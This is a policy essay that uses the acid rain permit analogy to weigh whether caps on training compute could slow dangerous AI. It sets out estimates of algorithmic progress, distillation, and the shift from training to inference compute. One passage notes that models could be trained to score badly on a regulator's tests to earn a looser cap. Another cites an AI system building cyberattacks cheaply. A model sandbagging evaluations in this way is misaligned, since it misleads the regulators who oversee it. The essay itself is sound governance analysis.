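Here F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. With the average k of 0.168, halving F lowers C by about 0.12, or two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. Training a second half-size model doesn't make up the difference. To hold the best models back by a full year, a cap would have to shrink the largest runs about 26-fold. By comparison, halving sulfur emissions roughly halved the harm.

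Compute spent on running models behaves more like tons of sulfur dioxide. Twice as many copies of a model that can break into computers can attack about twice as many targets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly models AI research labor as inference compute multiplied by a quality adjustment. Under this formula, enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, an AI system either can or can't do a task, and extra copies help only with the tasks it can do.

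### How fast the compute for a given capability falls

As developers find better methods and data, b rises and they need less compute to reach the same capability. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and have measured it in several ways.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collects results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fits a formula that predicts a model's error at guessing text from its size, its amount of training data and its date. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold each year. This estimate covers only pre-training.

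Ho and colleagues (2025) used the formula above, estimating k from 12 of Meta's Llama models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give factors of about 5 and 4, but the third gives 20.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the 2025 draft treaty, published a much faster estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis takes a dozen capability levels and, for each one, draws a line through the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

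Tadepalli averaged four earlier estimates and gave half the weight to one based on the falling price of using AI models. He wanted to know how much the compute needed to run a model has fallen, since that determines how many AI researchers a company could run. The table also includes an informal guess from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Estimate | Compute measured | Yearly fall | Range |
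|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Mostly pre-training | 20-fold, as an overall judgment | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold, as an overall judgment | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. Developers rarely disclose training compute, models soon score close to the maximum on most tests, and almost no public figures exist for the stages after pre-training. The estimates also depend on the method. Epoch AI reports an objection that the 2024 study treated all developers as equally good at any given time, and that progress could be up to nine times slower than the study found.

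The MIRI estimate looks shaky in places, with individual lines showing needed compute falling anywhere from 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. Removing two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, still leaves a median of 16-fold, and a commenter on the full post who had attributed the result to them withdrew the claim. The commenter still thought the estimate too high, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, but expected about a 13-fold fall over the following year. The evidence that needed compute falls several-fold a year is therefore fairly good, but it doesn't justify a precise figure.

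### A capability that needs 10^27 FLOP

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP today and each developer has a yearly quota of 10^26.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until the quota is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 30 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 15 months |
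| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9 months |

A quota set at a tenth of the compute currently needed to train a dangerous model would delay its training by nine months to two and a half years.

The run also needs fewer chips over time. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, it would take 100,000 chips for 116 days today. After two years of sixfold annual gains, it would take about 2,800, well below the roughly 10,000 chips at which satellite images reliably reveal a data center. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

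The faster rates apply best to capabilities that some model already has, because developers can train smaller models on a strong model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capability with 3 percent of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that this reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability but doesn't let a developer with the same compute go beyond it. If a cap took effect before anybody had used 10^27 FLOP to train a model, developers would have no model at that level to copy, so the compute needed to reach it would probably fall more slowly. The cap would have to bind everyone, though, because developers could train on the answers of a single foreign or secret model.

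### Cleaner coal and better algorithms

A permit market for compute would reward developers for finding more efficient algorithms, just as the Acid Rain Program rewarded utilities for switching to cleaner coal, even though a more efficient algorithm may not make the model any less dangerous. Suppose a developer has a quota of 10^26 FLOP, wants to train a model that needs 2 × 10^26, and would have to pay $60 million for each additional 10^25. A method that halves the compute would save it $600 million in permits, so it would spend up to that much to find such a method. If the method then spread through the industry, developers could do under a cap of 3 × 10^27 FLOP what used to take 6 × 10^27. Models would therefore become more capable while total FLOP stayed at the cap, whereas total emissions and the harm they caused stayed the same when a utility installed a scrubber and sold its spare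 allowances.

A cap on tons of coal would be a closer equivalent to a limit on training compute. Western coal gives less heat per ton than eastern coal, so utilities would have bought more high-sulfur eastern coal, and the cap could have made acid rain worse.

Some evidence suggests that scarce compute pushes developers toward efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American limits on chip exports gave Chinese companies a reason to economize. DeepSeek, one of those companies, activated only part of its model for each token, compressed the data the model keeps in memory, and matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. Bornstein and Bedi count this as a success, but similar gains would undermine a compute cap meant to limit danger.

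DeepSeek's case doesn't show how much of the gain came from scarcity. Epoch AI reasons that if efficiency improves several-fold a year everywhere, it is unsurprising that DeepSeek caught up within months, especially if it trained on other models' answers. Tadepalli estimates that doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, with a range of roughly 1.4 to 5.7. A cap that moved researchers from building larger models to saving compute would therefore affect the trend somewhat, but developers already have strong reasons to save compute, since they pay for the chips.

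### From training to inference

Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when the model answers. Reasoning models already do this by working through a problem at length before replying. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with about ten times the compute.

Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of how training and inference compute trade off. Training with 10 to 100 times more compute can cut the compute needed for each answer to about a tenth. Conversely, a developer limited to a tenth of the training compute would need roughly 3 to 10 times as much compute for each answer. A cap on training alone would therefore shift some computation to inference, much as a cap on one group of power plants can shift generation to plants outside it.

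The extra inference costs money every time someone uses the model, which limits how widely the developer can offer it. The cost may do little to prevent misuse. The MIRI post cites a study in which an AI system developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Cost could matter more for harder tasks, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million in computation today would cost $10,000 to $40,000 in two years.

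Barnett thinks inference is much harder to restrict than training, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. He thinks stopping developers from training a dangerous model would cost far less than controlling every machine that could run one. Very long computations might still need large clusters, which regulators could already be watching.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

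The best evidence for using compute as a proxy is that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Within each Llama family, the model trained with more compute was generally more capable. Ho and colleagues concluded in 2024 that growth in compute had contributed more to language models' progress than better algorithms had. If a regulator knows nothing else about two models released at the same time, a reasonable first guess is that the one trained with more compute is more dangerous.

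Guesses about a model's capability based on its training compute can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, but Epoch AI estimates that it used around a fifth of the training compute. Comparisons between models from different years are even less reliable. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, and does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used a tenth of the training compute of the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it.

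None of these studies measured danger. They mostly used tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming, and a model's skills are uneven. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better at programming, and worse at a task with images, than their overall capability predicted. A general score could similarly miss an unusual ability in biology, and FLOP are only a rough measure of even that score.

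### Lowering the cap every year

A regulator could lower the cap as efficiency improves, which EPA could not do with sulfur dioxide. To hold capability steady, a quota of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years of threefold annual gains, or to 4.6 × 10^23 after three years of sixfold annual gains. If the regulator planned for threefold gains and developers achieved sixfold, the third-year quota would allow eight times as much capability-adjusted compute as intended. A falling quota would also restrict hundreds of smaller developers.

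A quota law would at least supply the data researchers now lack, because developers would have to report verified compute for each model. The regulator could test the models every year, see how many FLOP each level of capability took, and reset the cap accordingly. It would need to keep the tests secret, or developers would train models to do badly on them to get a looser cap.

Banking unused quota causes problems under any such schedule. A saved sulfur allowance always covered one ton of emissions, but saved compute quota becomes more useful as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, 10^26 FLOP of quota saved for two years could train a model that would take 9 × 10^26 FLOP today, so developers would have a strong reason to hoard it. A regulator could shrink saved quota at the same rate as the cap, or forbid saving.

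Christoph's risk-weighted permits offer another way to adjust. In principle, a developer with a method twice as efficient could surrender twice as many permits per FLOP, which would cancel the reward for efficiency. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows that a method has no single efficiency figure. Compared with the older LSTM design, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. The permit weight would therefore depend on the performance level and the older method the regulator chose for comparison.

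Barnett would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable for a given amount of compute. Governments could track the fairly small number of people able to do such work and interview them regularly. He accepts that this would be hard to verify between countries and much less effective once AI systems can do the research. The restriction also conflicts with permit trading, which gives developers a financial incentive to do this research.

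### Whether slower growth is enough

A cap that never falls could still be useful if it slows progress, because it would stop the largest training runs from growing almost fivefold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that with fixed compute, better methods alone would still raise capability by about 0.3 a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 now. At that rate, what now takes two years would take almost four. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

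A cap might slow the improvement in methods too. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the historical gains they could reconstruct to two changes that help more as training runs get larger, so developers who could not scale up would have gained much less. Developers also need large experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues is limited, because their experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP and they extrapolated to 10^23, at least a thousand times less than today's largest runs use. Epoch AI also reports that models recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

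The slowdown might also not last. Tadepalli simulated what happens when AI systems do more and more AI research while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns that this figure is not a probability. His model leaves out the compute needed for training runs and experiments, so it can't show whether capping that compute would prevent the acceleration. It does suggest that a quota on training compute alone would miss an important input, the inference compute that runs the AI researchers.
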